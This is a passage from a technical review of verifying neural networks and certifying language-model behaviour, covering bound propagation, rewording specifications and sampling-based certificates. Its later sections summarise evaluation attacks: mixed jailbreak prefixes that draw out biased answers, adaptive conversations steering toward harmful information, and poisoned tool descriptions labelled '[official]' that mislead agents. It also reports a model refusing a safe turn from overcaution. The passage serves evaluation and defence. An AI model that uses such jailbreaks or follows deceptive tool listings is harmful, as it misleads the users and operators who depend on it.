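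The benefit shrinks when ordinary layers follow the attention, as they do in any real transformer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, a network with one attention layer followed by a ReLU layer classified 70.8 percent of images correctly. The new method raised the share of all images that were both correctly classified and certified from 45.6 to 48.4 percent at ε = 0.01, from 5.6 to 14 percent at 0.02, and from zero to 5.8 percent at 0.03. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, the network classified only 34.6 percent correctly, and the share at ε = 0.01 rose from 0.4 to 2.6 percent.

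For longer sequences, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used artificial attention problems at ε = 0.02, with 600 trials for each length. The exact method certified 18 percent of the problems with 4 tokens, 5.3 percent with 8, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128.

The other measurements suggest that this happened because the longer problems had almost no margin left to certify, not because the bounds became much looser. The average gap between the certified margin and the lowest margin found by attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54 as the length went from 4 tokens to 128, while the lowest margin found by attack fell from 0.25 to 0.01. Even fairly tight bounds would therefore have failed on the longer problems. The trained 49-token digit network, which kept a healthy margin, did better than the 16-token one.

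No sound method that uses only the coefficients and a separate range for each score can give a tighter lower bound than the exact method. However, the exact method does not account for the scores all coming from the same image, which means they may never reach their worst values together. Scores and values may also never reach their worst cases together, and the same is true of different tokens.

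### Vision transformers in the competition

The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers that classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One network has two layers and the other has three, with three heads in each layer. One divides a photograph into 4 patches and the other into 16. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same two networks for the 2025 competition.

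The queries let each colour value change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN settled 61.5 percent of them within the limit of 100 seconds per query. As with CIFAR-100, the proposers had removed the queries that basic CROWN could easily prove, so the share would be higher on ordinary images.

Large networks were also manageable in the cGAN benchmark because they had few inputs. The benchmark joins a network that generates road scenes to one that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the scene. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but only five inputs can vary. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries.

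The competition's queries about sentences cover only a small classifier that takes a sentence's embedding as input. Sentence-BERT, the transformer that produces the embedding, is not part of the verified network.

All these tests also avoid the usual form of layer normalisation, which divides each token's numbers by a measure of their spread. The spread depends on the input, so both numbers in the division are uncertain. The competition networks use constants fixed during training instead. The eight standard text models in the BuFFeT tests leave out the division, and the one-layer image classifiers leave out layer normalisation altogether.

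### Contexts of unlimited length

In a transformer, each new token can attend to every earlier one, so verification becomes more expensive as the text gets longer. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size summary, called the state, and update it after each token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that a fixed-size state can allow guarantees that hold for preceding text of any length.

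In Mamba, each number h in the state follows the rule

new h = a·h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the recent input. Given a range for a and a range for u at every step, interval arithmetic computes the exact range of h. Repeating the rule therefore adds no looseness of its own, although the ranges for a and u may already be loose.

This fails for some other models whose state rotates at each step. Xie and Alanwar give an example with a state of two numbers. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85 percent of its length, and adds an input that can vary by at most ε. The state always stays within 4.7ε of zero. But if the verifier bounds the state with an upright box, it must fit a larger upright box around the turned one at each step, which enlarges the box more than the step shrinks it. The computed limits grow by about 20 percent per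 step and pass 200 million times ε after 100 steps. If the verifier uses a disk instead, the limit stays at 4.7ε.

For models like Mamba, Xie and Alanwar derive certificates that cover any number of copies of a passage placed before a document, even if each copy varies differently. Computing one takes the same time for ten copies as for a million. When they trained models for these certificates, small models of a simpler type, minGRU, kept an accuracy above 80 percent in every run, and their certificates covered nearly as many documents as when no text preceded the documents. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78 percent in two of three runs. The method can in principle cover every text made from a given set of tokens, but in the tests this was informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

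These results do not transfer to transformers, which have no fixed-size state to follow.

### The distance to language models

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as the competition's vision transformers. It is 700 to 800 times as large as the six-layer text classifiers in the BuFFeT tests, whose layer sizes imply roughly 9 million weights, not counting the word embeddings. But those tests changed one word at a time and involved a single classification, whereas a language model may have to handle changes throughout a long prompt and then generate a whole response.

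Memory is one obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each query. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which each token attends to itself and the earlier ones, each head computes about 500,000 scores, each a sum of 128 products. o-BuFFeT needs two slopes per product, one for the upper limit and one for the lower. If each slope takes 4 bytes, the slopes for the scores alone take about 500 gigabytes, while the model's weights take 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Doubling the prompt length would roughly quadruple the memory for the slopes.

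More hardware would solve that problem, at least for prompts of moderate length, because a data centre has far more than 500 gigabytes of GPU memory. It would also take new software to divide the slopes among GPUs, which the multi-GPU work in the previous section does not yet do.

Running time is a similar obstacle. Going from three layers to six made o-BuFFeT nine to ten times slower. If every further doubling of depth slowed it by the same factor, a 32-layer network of the same width would take two to three days per task. That is slow but acceptable for an important certificate, and faster machines would shorten it.

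A larger computer does not reduce looseness, because the same method still computes the same bounds. The BuFFeT results suggest that looseness grows with depth. With one layer, the older planes did about as well as the optimised ones, but with six layers they sometimes certified little more than a quarter of the distance that the optimised ones did. Looseness can also grow quickly with the size of the perturbation set. On the 16-token network that tells 0 from 1, CROWN's average lower limit on the margin fell from 1.9 at ε = 0.02 to −8.3 at 0.03 and −74.5 at 0.05. With exact softmax, it fell only from 4.6 to 2.4 and −2.1 at the same values of ε. The evidence that looseness grows with sequence length is weaker, since it hardly grew in the artificial attention problems.

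Extra computing power can reduce looseness in two ways. A verifier can take more steps to optimize its slopes, as o-BuFFeT does, or split the query into more cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting soon requires more computation than any computer can provide. Better mathematical methods have sometimes proved more with far less computation. In one set of 24 small attention problems, branch and bound proved 12 with a limit of ten minutes each, while the exact softmax method proved 15 in about 0.03 seconds each. In another set, they proved 7 and 12 respectively. However, on a network with several heads at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN certified 41 percent of images and the exact softmax method certified 34 percent.

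To measure how loose a verifier's bounds are, researchers need transformers whose correct answers they know. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes how to construct attention networks that are robust by design. The construction keeps each token's highest-scoring partner the same throughout the perturbation set. It then limits how far the attention output can move, using the fact that a softmax's output moves at most half as far as its scores. The final classifier has a wide enough margin that this movement cannot change the classification. If a verifier answers "unknown" for such a network, the cause must be its bounds or its time limit, because the property is known to be true.

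Work on larger models has begun. In ZonoGPT (2026), cited by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of NeuralSAT adapt zonotopes, aiming to verify large GPT models.

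## How can robustness to rewording be specified?

A picture stays recognisable when every pixel gets slightly brighter, so a small distance makes a sensible perturbation set for images. Words cannot change slightly. Changing a single letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share only the word "a" and ask the same thing. For a classifier f and a sentence s, the requirement people have in mind is

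for every sentence s′ that means the same as s, f(s′) = f(s).

Nobody has a formula for whether two texts mean the same thing, so researchers use a condition that a program can check instead. The value of the resulting certificate depends on how well that condition matches sameness of meaning.

### Lists of synonyms and deleted words

The most direct replacement is a list. For each word wi in a sentence w, let S(wi) contain the word itself and its permitted substitutes. The condition is then

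for every w′ with each w′i in S(wi), f(w′) = f(w).

This perturbation set is finite, so a program could in principle run the classifier on every sentence in it. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5^20 versions, about 95 trillion. At a million sentences per second, checking them would take three years. A ten-word sentence would take ten seconds, but every extra word multiplies the time by five.

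A continuous region avoids the need to check each sentence separately. The verifier looks up the embeddings of a word's five choices and takes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which gives a box. For the 20-word sentence, 100 embeddings give 20 boxes. One pass of bound propagation covers every combination, so a proof for the boxes holds for all 95 trillion sentences. But the boxes also contain points that are not the embedding of any word. If the classifier's answer changes at such a point, the proof fails even if the answer is the same for every real sentence.

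In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) review methods of this kind from 2019 onwards, most of which use interval bounds on networks with roughly 100,000 parameters. They note that a list of substitutions can be wrong in context. For example, replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

Deleted words need a different condition on the output, since deleting "not" should often change the answer. In work from 2020 that Casadio and colleagues summarise, Welbl and others require only that the model not become more confident as words disappear. If c is the class predicted for w, and p(c | w) is the probability the model gives it, the condition is

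for every set D of word positions, p(c | w without D) ≤ p(c | w).

A 20-word sentence has 2^20 such sets, about a million. Even this weaker condition is not always right. A classifier that labels "a terrible trailer for a wonderful film" positive could reasonably become more confident if "terrible" is removed.

### Balls around word embeddings

A third perturbation set lets each word's embedding move by up to ε in any direction. Let e(wi) be the embedding of word i and let F be the rest of the classifier. The condition is

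for every z1, …, zn with distance(zi, e(wi)) ≤ ε for each i, F(z1, …, zn) = f(w).

The BuFFeT tests in the previous section used this condition and moved only one word's embedding at a time. The condition alone may cover no rewordings, because the ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word's embedding.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, connect the ball to actual words by comparing its radius with the distances between words. They search for the largest radius, ε_max, at which a verifier can still prove that the answer stays the same. They then compute δ, the largest distance between a word of interest and any of its listed substitutes. If δ ≤ ε_max, the balls contain every listed substitute, so the proof covers every combination of them and establishes the synonym condition deterministically.

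The method works only if related words have similar embeddings, so Chen and colleagues first train the embeddings to bring pairs such as "man" and "woman" closer together and move unrelated words further apart. They freeze these embeddings, then train a transformer on them to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 from a sentence describing the person's entry in the 1994 US census. They use the term "formal fairness certificate" for a proof that gendered words cannot change the prediction. A second task is to detect toxic comments when the writer swaps one abusive term for another.

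| Task | Transformer layers | Accuracy | Certified, of 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gendered words | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Income, gendered words | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments, abusive words | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The verifier is sound but incomplete, so the drop from 90 to 12 percent may reflect looser bounds in the deeper network, real unfairness, or both. The paper also describes the income sentences as held out in one place and as taken from the training set in another, so the model may have been trained on them.

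The meaning of the certificate depends on the list of substitutes. Chen and colleagues take the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female" in the embedding they trained, which also supplies the distances. This is acceptable for gender, because each word appears in the other's list and the certificate therefore covers the most important swap. It is more doubtful for abusive terms, because their neighbours include word fragments such as "er".

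A certified classifier can still treat men and women differently on average. For example, it can rely on occupation, which is correlated with gender and which the certificate holds fixed. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to deleting gender from the data.

Balls and synonym lists also keep the number and order of words fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a certificate would protect against disguised spellings of swear words, but this holds only if the new spelling has as many tokens as the old one and its embedding lies inside the ball. They left out BERT, a widely used language model with 110 million parameters, because they considered it intractable to verify.

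### Regions built from paraphrases

Some models turn a whole sentence into one embedding of fixed length, however many words it has. A region around such embeddings can include sentences with different words in a different order. Casadio and colleagues build these regions as follows:

1. Take a sentence whose correct class is known and generate up to 16 variants of it. Five contain a typing error, six have a change such as a repeated word or a different tense, and five are rephrasings by a language model called Vicuna.
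2. Compute an embedding for each variant with Sentence-BERT, a transformer with 22 million parameters. The classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
3. Enclose the embeddings of the sentence and its variants in the smallest box that contains them all.
4. Train the classifier to give the right answer throughout each box, by searching the box for the point where it does worst and adjusting the weights to correct that point.
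5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

If E is the embedding model, N the classifier, c the correct class and H the box, the condition is

for every z in H, N(z) = c, where H contains E(s), E(s1), …, E(s16).

Before drawing the boxes, the program rotates the coordinates to align with the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If the embeddings lie along a diagonal, a box aligned with the original axes is mostly empty, but a rotated box can fit them closely. The team's tool, ANTONIO, carries out the procedure and lets users replace each part, such as the embedding model or the verifier.

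Casadio and colleagues applied the method to two data sets. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 questions, half of which a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it is not human. The other set contains 2,917 questions from Reddit. About half are medical questions, which a cautious chatbot might decline to answer. Missing a question that calls for disclosure, or a medical question, is worse than a false alarm, so they verified only those two classes. A variant can differ somewhat in meaning from the original if it still belongs to the same class, as "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still calls for disclosure.

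The table compares these boxes with purely geometric regions, using a classifier with ordinary training and an incomplete verifier called ERAN. "Contained" is the share of newly generated variants that fall inside at least one region, whether or not the verifier proved anything about that region. The boxes in the last row use word-level changes for the robot questions and rephrasings by a program called Polyjuice for the medical ones.

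| Regions | Robot: verified | Robot: contained | Medical: verified | Medical: contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cube around each sentence, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Box around each sentence's variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no variants. On the medical data, they contained 10 of 11,209. Boxes around variants are easier to verify than cubes of similar volume and contain more variants, although the difference in coverage on the medical data is negligible.

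Training inside the boxes and using Marabou, a stronger and complete verifier, raised the share verified in the last row to 45 percent for robot questions and 82 percent for medical ones. α,β-CROWN reached 88 percent on the medical boxes. On medical boxes built from typing errors, simply adding variants to the training data lowered the share that Marabou verified from 64 to 37 percent, while training against the worst point in each box raised it to 78 percent.

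### Which sentences lie inside a verified region?

A verified region contains infinitely many points, but it could contain no sentences other than those used to build it. The proof would then be correct but of almost no use. Casadio and colleagues accept this objection for the smallest cubes, whose results they call "pragmatically useless". For the larger boxes, they respond by counting the other sentences that fall inside.

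They did so in a second experiment, which used all 16 kinds of variant and Marabou as the verifier. In some runs, a filter discarded variants whose embeddings pointed in too different a direction from the original's.

| Data and training | Regions verified | Variants inside a verified region | Regions containing a sentence of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 of 3,400 |
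| Robot, inside boxes | 15.9% | 19.0% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot, inside boxes, filtered | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 of 3,400 |
| Medical, ordinary | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical, inside boxes | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical, inside boxes, filtered | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0 of 989 |

The third column may simply reflect the share of boxes verified, although Casadio and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the guarantee extends to unseen sentences. The 15,530 medical variants seem to come from the same 989 sentences as the boxes, at up to 16 variants each. A box contains every variant used to build it, so if these are the same variants, the share inside verified boxes should roughly equal the share of boxes verified. The two shares are almost equal in the table.

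The newly generated variants in the earlier table are better evidence. Boxes built from word-level changes contained 47.7 percent of them, even though the variants included typing errors, which were not used to build the boxes. Casadio and colleagues find this encouraging because the boxes together fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the space that the data set occupies. The small volume is less impressive than it looks, because halving a box's width in each of 30 directions shrinks its volume to about a billionth. The 47.7 percent also counts variants in unverified boxes. A more convincing test would measure how many human-written rewordings of the questions fall in a verified box.

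The opposite failure is a region that contains a sentence with another meaning. In the worst case, this happened in three regions, which is 0.09 percent of all 3,400 but roughly 0.4 percent of the about 740 that were verified. Of 40,270 variants of questions that needed no disclosure, 101 fell inside a verified region. One was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which differs from a question about robots by one noun. Here the error is harmless, because the chatbot would only disclose its identity unnecessarily. It would matter more if a dangerous request fell inside a region verified as containing only safe ones.

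Some errors come from the paraphrases themselves. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and changed sentences. One judged that 78 percent of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions still belonged to the original class, and the other judged that 70 percent did, compared with 88 and 85 percent of the simpler edits. They agreed poorly on individual sentences, which shows that the requirement is vague even for people. Vicuna also turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?" and "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

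The filter discarded a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions. However, it compares sentences by their embeddings, so it cannot detect a change in meaning when the embedding model places the two sentences close together.

Casadio and colleagues also reply that no embedding can capture meaning perfectly, and that verification of image classifiers has a similar problem because a large enough distance allows unrecognisable pictures. They conclude that researchers should always report how many sentences of each kind their regions contain. This standard is reasonable, but the quality of the specification then has to be tested empirically, because the proof doesn't establish it.

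### What safeNLP leaves outside the proof

This work produced safeNLP, the competition benchmark mentioned earlier, which has 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters. There are two classifiers, one for each data set, each with 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, each query is a check, limited to 20 seconds, of whether the classifier assigns every point in a box to the class it must recognise.

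*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports proofs for some of the queries and counterexamples for others. Each of these counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers that nobody can turn back into a sentence. It may correspond to a question that the chatbot would get wrong, or to no sentence at all.

The queries are easy because they leave out Sentence-BERT, which is about 5,000 times as large as the classifier. The proof establishes that N(z) = c for every z in H. To conclude that rewording a question cannot change the answer, one would also need this:

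for every s′ that means the same as s, E(s′) lies in H.

No one has proved this for any of the boxes. Including Sentence-BERT in the verified network would not be enough either, because the statement would still contain the phrase "means the same".

A program can check whether the guarantee applies to a particular question by running Sentence-BERT on it and testing whether the resulting 30 numbers lie inside a verified box. Casadio and colleagues propose a filter that uses the verified boxes together with the classifier. It would sit in front of a language model and send the questions it catches to a rule-based system. The boxes alone would be enough to redirect a question that falls inside one, but for any other question the system has to rely on the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

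Training inside the boxes also improves that accuracy. On reworded test questions about robots, the share of relevant questions that the classifier recognised rose from 72 to 95 percent. But false alarms increased, so the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 95 to 81 percent.

### Estimating robustness by sampling

Sampling makes it possible to test the whole system, including the embedding model. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, apply a method called RoMA, which estimates

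the probability that f(w′) = f(w), for a random w′ from the perturbation set.

RoMA generates up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing random words with close neighbours in Word2Vec, a published set of word embeddings. It records the runner-up class's score for each variant and calculates how often that class would win. Like the sampling method in the first section, it requires the scores to follow a normal distribution, which it checks with a statistical test.

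Levy and colleagues checked the estimates on six small artificial networks for which an algorithm called Exact Count can compute the true probability. Every estimate was within one percentage point of the exact value. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour and was faster on two of the six. On five collision-avoidance networks, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so there was no exact value for comparison. None of these networks processed text.

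Levy and colleagues then tested two versions of BERT that judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. On average, one version stayed correct on 97.2 percent of the variants and the other on 96.6 percent. But the scores were normally distributed for only 82 and 75 percent of the 1,821 test sentences, respectively. The choice of neighbours is also a concern, because "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and so can have close embeddings. A classifier is right to change its answer when one of these words replaces the other.

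A language model could be checked directly for robustness to typing errors, because a sentence has a limited number of single-letter replacements. For the better version of BERT, robustness was 94.4 percent in a sample of 500 sentences and 94.6 percent in a full count over all the test sentences. For the other version, it was 93.9 and 93.8 percent. The sample estimates were accurate even though the scores failed the test for a normal distribution.

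An average of 97 percent is useful for comparing models or predicting their performance under ordinary variation in wording, but it does not rule out attacks.

Randomized smoothing, the majority-vote method from the first section, can cover every rewording in a set. In the review by Casadio and colleagues, smoothing methods for text handle transformers with 100 million to a billion parameters, while the deterministic methods they list handle at most around a million.

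## How can a specification cover the prompts given to a language model?

The rewordings in the previous section all start from one sentence, but users of a language model can type anything. Current models would fail a specification requiring that no prompt produce a harmful or biased response. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that there are so many possible prompts that some will always lead to a biased response, and that attack algorithms can find them. A verifier that searched for a single counterexample would therefore reject both models that rarely give such responses and models that often do.

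Proving anything about all prompts is also impractical. The methods in earlier sections need the model's weights, which are secret for models such as GPT-4, and language models are far too large for these methods. A program can't try every prompt either, because there are about 10^10,000 prompts of up to 2,000 tokens.

Researchers therefore specify a distribution of prompts and bound a probability:

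the probability that O(x, y) = 1, for a random prompt x from Δ and the model's response y.

Here Δ is the distribution, which replaces a perturbation set. O is an oracle, a fixed procedure that returns 1 if a single response satisfies the property and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can estimate this probability without access to the weights.

### A conversation as a path through related questions

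*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such specifications. The specification's writer describes the possible scenarios as a graph, a set of labelled nodes with edges between related ones. Each run of the program picks a random part of the graph, inserts its labels into a template to make a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and applies the oracle.

The following program checks whether a chatbot discloses that it is not human when someone asks twice in different words:

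```
q1 := Node(L{"Are you a robot?"})
q2 := Node(L{"Am I speaking with a person?"})
q3 := Node(L{"Is a human typing these answers?"})
q4 := Node(L{"Is this an automated service?"})
e12 := Edge(q1, q2)
e13 := Edge(q1, q3)
e23 := Edge(q2, q3)
e34 := Edge(q3, q4)
G := Graph({q1, q2, q3, q4}, {e12, e13, e23, e34})

estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson" :
a := sample(meas({q1, q2, q3, q4}))
b := sample(meas(NB(a)))
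g := a + b
p1 := format("{a}", g)
r1 := L(p1)
p2 := p1 + r1 + format("{b}", g)
r2 := L(p2)
toEstimate((discloses(r1) = 1) and (discloses(r2) = 1))
```

The first nine lines build the graph. The `estimateProb` line sets 1,000 runs and a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. The next two lines draw the first question `a` from the whole graph and the second question `b` from the neighbours of `a`. `L(p1)` is the model's response to the first question. The second prompt contains the whole conversation so far (the first question, that response and the new question). `discloses` is the oracle, and a run passes only if both responses pass.

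The function `meas` assigns each candidate a weight, and `sample` turns the weights into probabilities. With equal weights, each question has a 1/4 chance of coming first. Since q4 has only one neighbour, the conversation "q4, then q3" has a probability of 1/4. The reverse order has a probability of 1/12 because q3 has three neighbours, so the first conversation counts three times as much in the final estimate. Anyone who thinks this is unrealistic has to change the weights.

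The program follows a specification from *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) for conversations that try to draw harmful information out of a model. The original specification uses graphs with thousands of questions and joins questions whose embeddings are similar. In an adaptive version, the next question must be closer to a harmful goal if the model complies and further away if it refuses.

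The adaptive rule can run out of questions. In Chaudhary and colleagues' seven-question Lumos example, a conversation may start with the question closest to the goal. If the model complies, the rule has no closer neighbour to draw, and drawing from an empty set is an error in Lumos. Whoever writes the specification then has to decide how to count that run. Dropping it would remove a conversation in which the model had just complied with the most harmful question.

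### What the formal semantics guarantees

The confidence interval is valid only if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. In a general-purpose language, a programmer could easily break this condition by leaving part of one conversation in a variable that the next run uses.

The formal semantics of Lumos prevents that mistake by defining `estimateProb` to run the lines up to `toEstimate` once per sample, each time from the same starting state and with fresh random numbers. Events within a run may depend on each other, as the second question depends on the first, but no run affects another.

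This guarantee relies on programs outside the language, including the model and the oracle. They must not carry information from one run to the next, so an oracle that is itself a language model needs a new session each time. They must also behave the same way throughout the evaluation, so a company that updated its model halfway through would break this condition. Lumos cannot check either requirement. A Lumos program can also call a tool to reword its prompts, but Lumos checks only that the tool returns text, not that the text keeps the prompt's meaning.

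The graph operations take little time. In the tests by Chaudhary and colleagues, waiting for the model took 99 percent of the total time, so producing a certificate takes essentially as long as collecting the model's responses.

### How many samples does a low failure rate need?

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses only the number of runs and failures. Unlike the RoMA method in the previous section, it makes no assumption about how a model's scores are distributed.

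Suppose 50 runs produce no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows an error of 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper limit is the p for which

(1 − p)^50 = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071.

The failure probability is therefore at most about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If some runs fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would have a 2.5 percent chance of occurring. The lower limit is the value of p at which that many failures or more would have a 2.5 percent chance.

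| Runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.56% |
| 36,900 | 0.010% | 0.015% |

Getting the limit below 1 in 10,000 takes about 37,000 runs if none fails, or about 56,000 if one does. With three questions per conversation, 37,000 runs require 111,000 model responses and as many oracle decisions.

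A new failure can also raise the interval's upper limit. If the 51st run fails after 50 clean ones, the limit goes from 7.1 to 10.4 percent. Evaluators have to fix the number of runs in advance, because the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds if they keep sampling until the interval looks good.

Rare failures are hard to detect this way. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 will pass all of 50 runs about 95 percent of the time. When no run fails, the lower limit on the model's failure probability is zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises as trivial.

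Simpler intervals can be misleading with so few samples. The usual textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many samples roughly follow a normal distribution. For 50 runs with no failures, that formula gives an interval from zero to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that in simulated evaluations with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, when they were meant to do so 95 percent of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is. They are often wider than necessary, but for a certificate that is a safer error than being too narrow.

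### Two vision-language models on the road

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023 and Qwen2-VL from 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters. A Lumos program describes a road scene as a small graph containing, for example, a car, a barrier and rain. A simulator turns it into a picture. The model then answers one of three questions:

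- Is a right turn possible? The road is always clear, so the right answer is always yes.
- Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop? The answer is yes if there is a barrier ahead and no if the road is empty.
- Does a building block the route? The obstacle is always a barrier, so the right answer is always no.

The table gives the 95 percent interval for the probability of a correct answer, based on 200 samples according to the paper.

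| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Stopping | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Stopping | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Building | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Building | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The sample size may be wrong for some rows. The paper gives Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather as 83.2 percent, which is impossible with 200 answers but would fit 208 correct out of 250. Using 250 instead of 200 barely changes the intervals.

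In the error Chaudhary and colleagues show from Qwen2-VL on right turns in rain, the model is too cautious, advising against a turn because visibility is poor. They call the model's result in this scenario a critical safety failure, but such caution is not an obvious way to cause a crash, though it would make a car annoying to ride in and perhaps a hazard to the traffic behind it.

LLaVA's result for stopping in clear weather is more alarming. It answers wrongly in at least 70 percent of scenes. If half the scenes contain a barrier, wrong answers on empty roads can account for at most 50 percent of all scenes, so LLaVA must miss the barrier in at least 20 percent of all scenes, or at least 40 percent of those that contain one. In one case, it described the road as clear when a barrier was directly in front of the car.

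The questions that always have the same correct answer are weak specifications. A model could score 100 percent on the right-turn questions by always answering "yes", and on the building questions by always answering "no". Adding scenes with a blocked turn, or with a real building in the way, would fix this.

Nothing in the right-turn specification's Lumos graph is random, so all the variety comes from how the simulator places objects. The certificate therefore covers the simulator's scenes and may not hold on real streets.

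Each of the twelve intervals has 95 percent confidence on its own. For 95 percent confidence that all twelve are correct, each would need about 99.6 percent confidence, which would make it about one and a half times as wide.

### Fairness and medical questions

Lumos can also express several certificates that researchers first wrote as separate programs. Chaudhary and colleagues' 2024 paper on fairness uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, such as requests to complete a sentence about a male or a female engineer. The program adds the same random text to the start of both prompts, and the oracle checks whether the two responses show bias. This requirement is a hyperproperty, like the fairness requirements in Vehicle.

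The random text comes from one of three distributions. The first produces random tokens. The second mixes and alters known jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. The third adds noise to a jailbreak's embeddings, which requires access to the model. Each certificate uses 50 samples, so the best possible result is a range of 93 to 100 percent for the probability of an unbiased response.

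The next table gives results for 250 gender prompts. Its last column gives the average lower limit and the average upper limit across these prompts.

| Model | No added text | One fixed jailbreak | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased when tested with one fixed jailbreak, but testing with the distribution of altered jailbreaks revealed some bias. A model that refuses both prompts also counts as unbiased, which partly explains the good results for Claude and GPT-4.

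Certificates for reading comprehension start from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as nodes and labelled edges. The Lumos version uses PrimeKG, a medical graph with more than 100,000 nodes. Its program draws a random drug, a disease it treats, and a disease for which it is dangerous. The model reads text about all three and picks the drug from four options. The program checks that only one option is correct. The example program takes 1,000 samples, and its oracle only has to compare the chosen option with the right one. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, an early version of this work, found that larger models were more likely to answer correctly.

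### Conversations and the choice of tools

For the conversation graphs described above, Wang and colleagues report lower limits on the probability of a catastrophic response, which reached 70 percent for the worst model on some distributions. A moderate number of conversations is enough to establish such a result because it does not depend on observing a rare event.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studies agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs, known as tools. When an agent has hundreds of tools, a search program first picks ten that seem relevant to the request, and the model chooses one based on their names and descriptions. Anyone can publish tools in an open registry, so some descriptions may be misleading.

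Each trial starts with a request and 300 genuine tools. Another language model then writes five extra tools. After the agent chooses a tool, this model replaces its five with new ones based on that choice. This continues for ten rounds. The trial passes only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round.

Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials and computed a one-sided upper limit on the probability of passing. They tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which chose a suitable tool 71 to 77 percent of the time without any added tools. This rate fell sharply when the added tools looked more official than the genuine ones, for instance with "[official]" in their names. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the upper limit was 50 percent after one round and 20 percent after ten. Adding near-copies that crowd out the genuine tools had a similar effect.

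The fall from 50 to 20 percent partly reflects the rule that one wrong choice fails the whole trial. This rule suits mistakes an agent cannot undo, such as exposing private data, but is too strict for tasks the agent can retry. The result after one round is easier to compare with the original accuracy.

Making the search program always include a suitable tool raised the ten-round limit only from 20 to 43 percent, so the model also contributed to the failures. None of the five defences tested raised the limit above 30 percent for official-looking tools.

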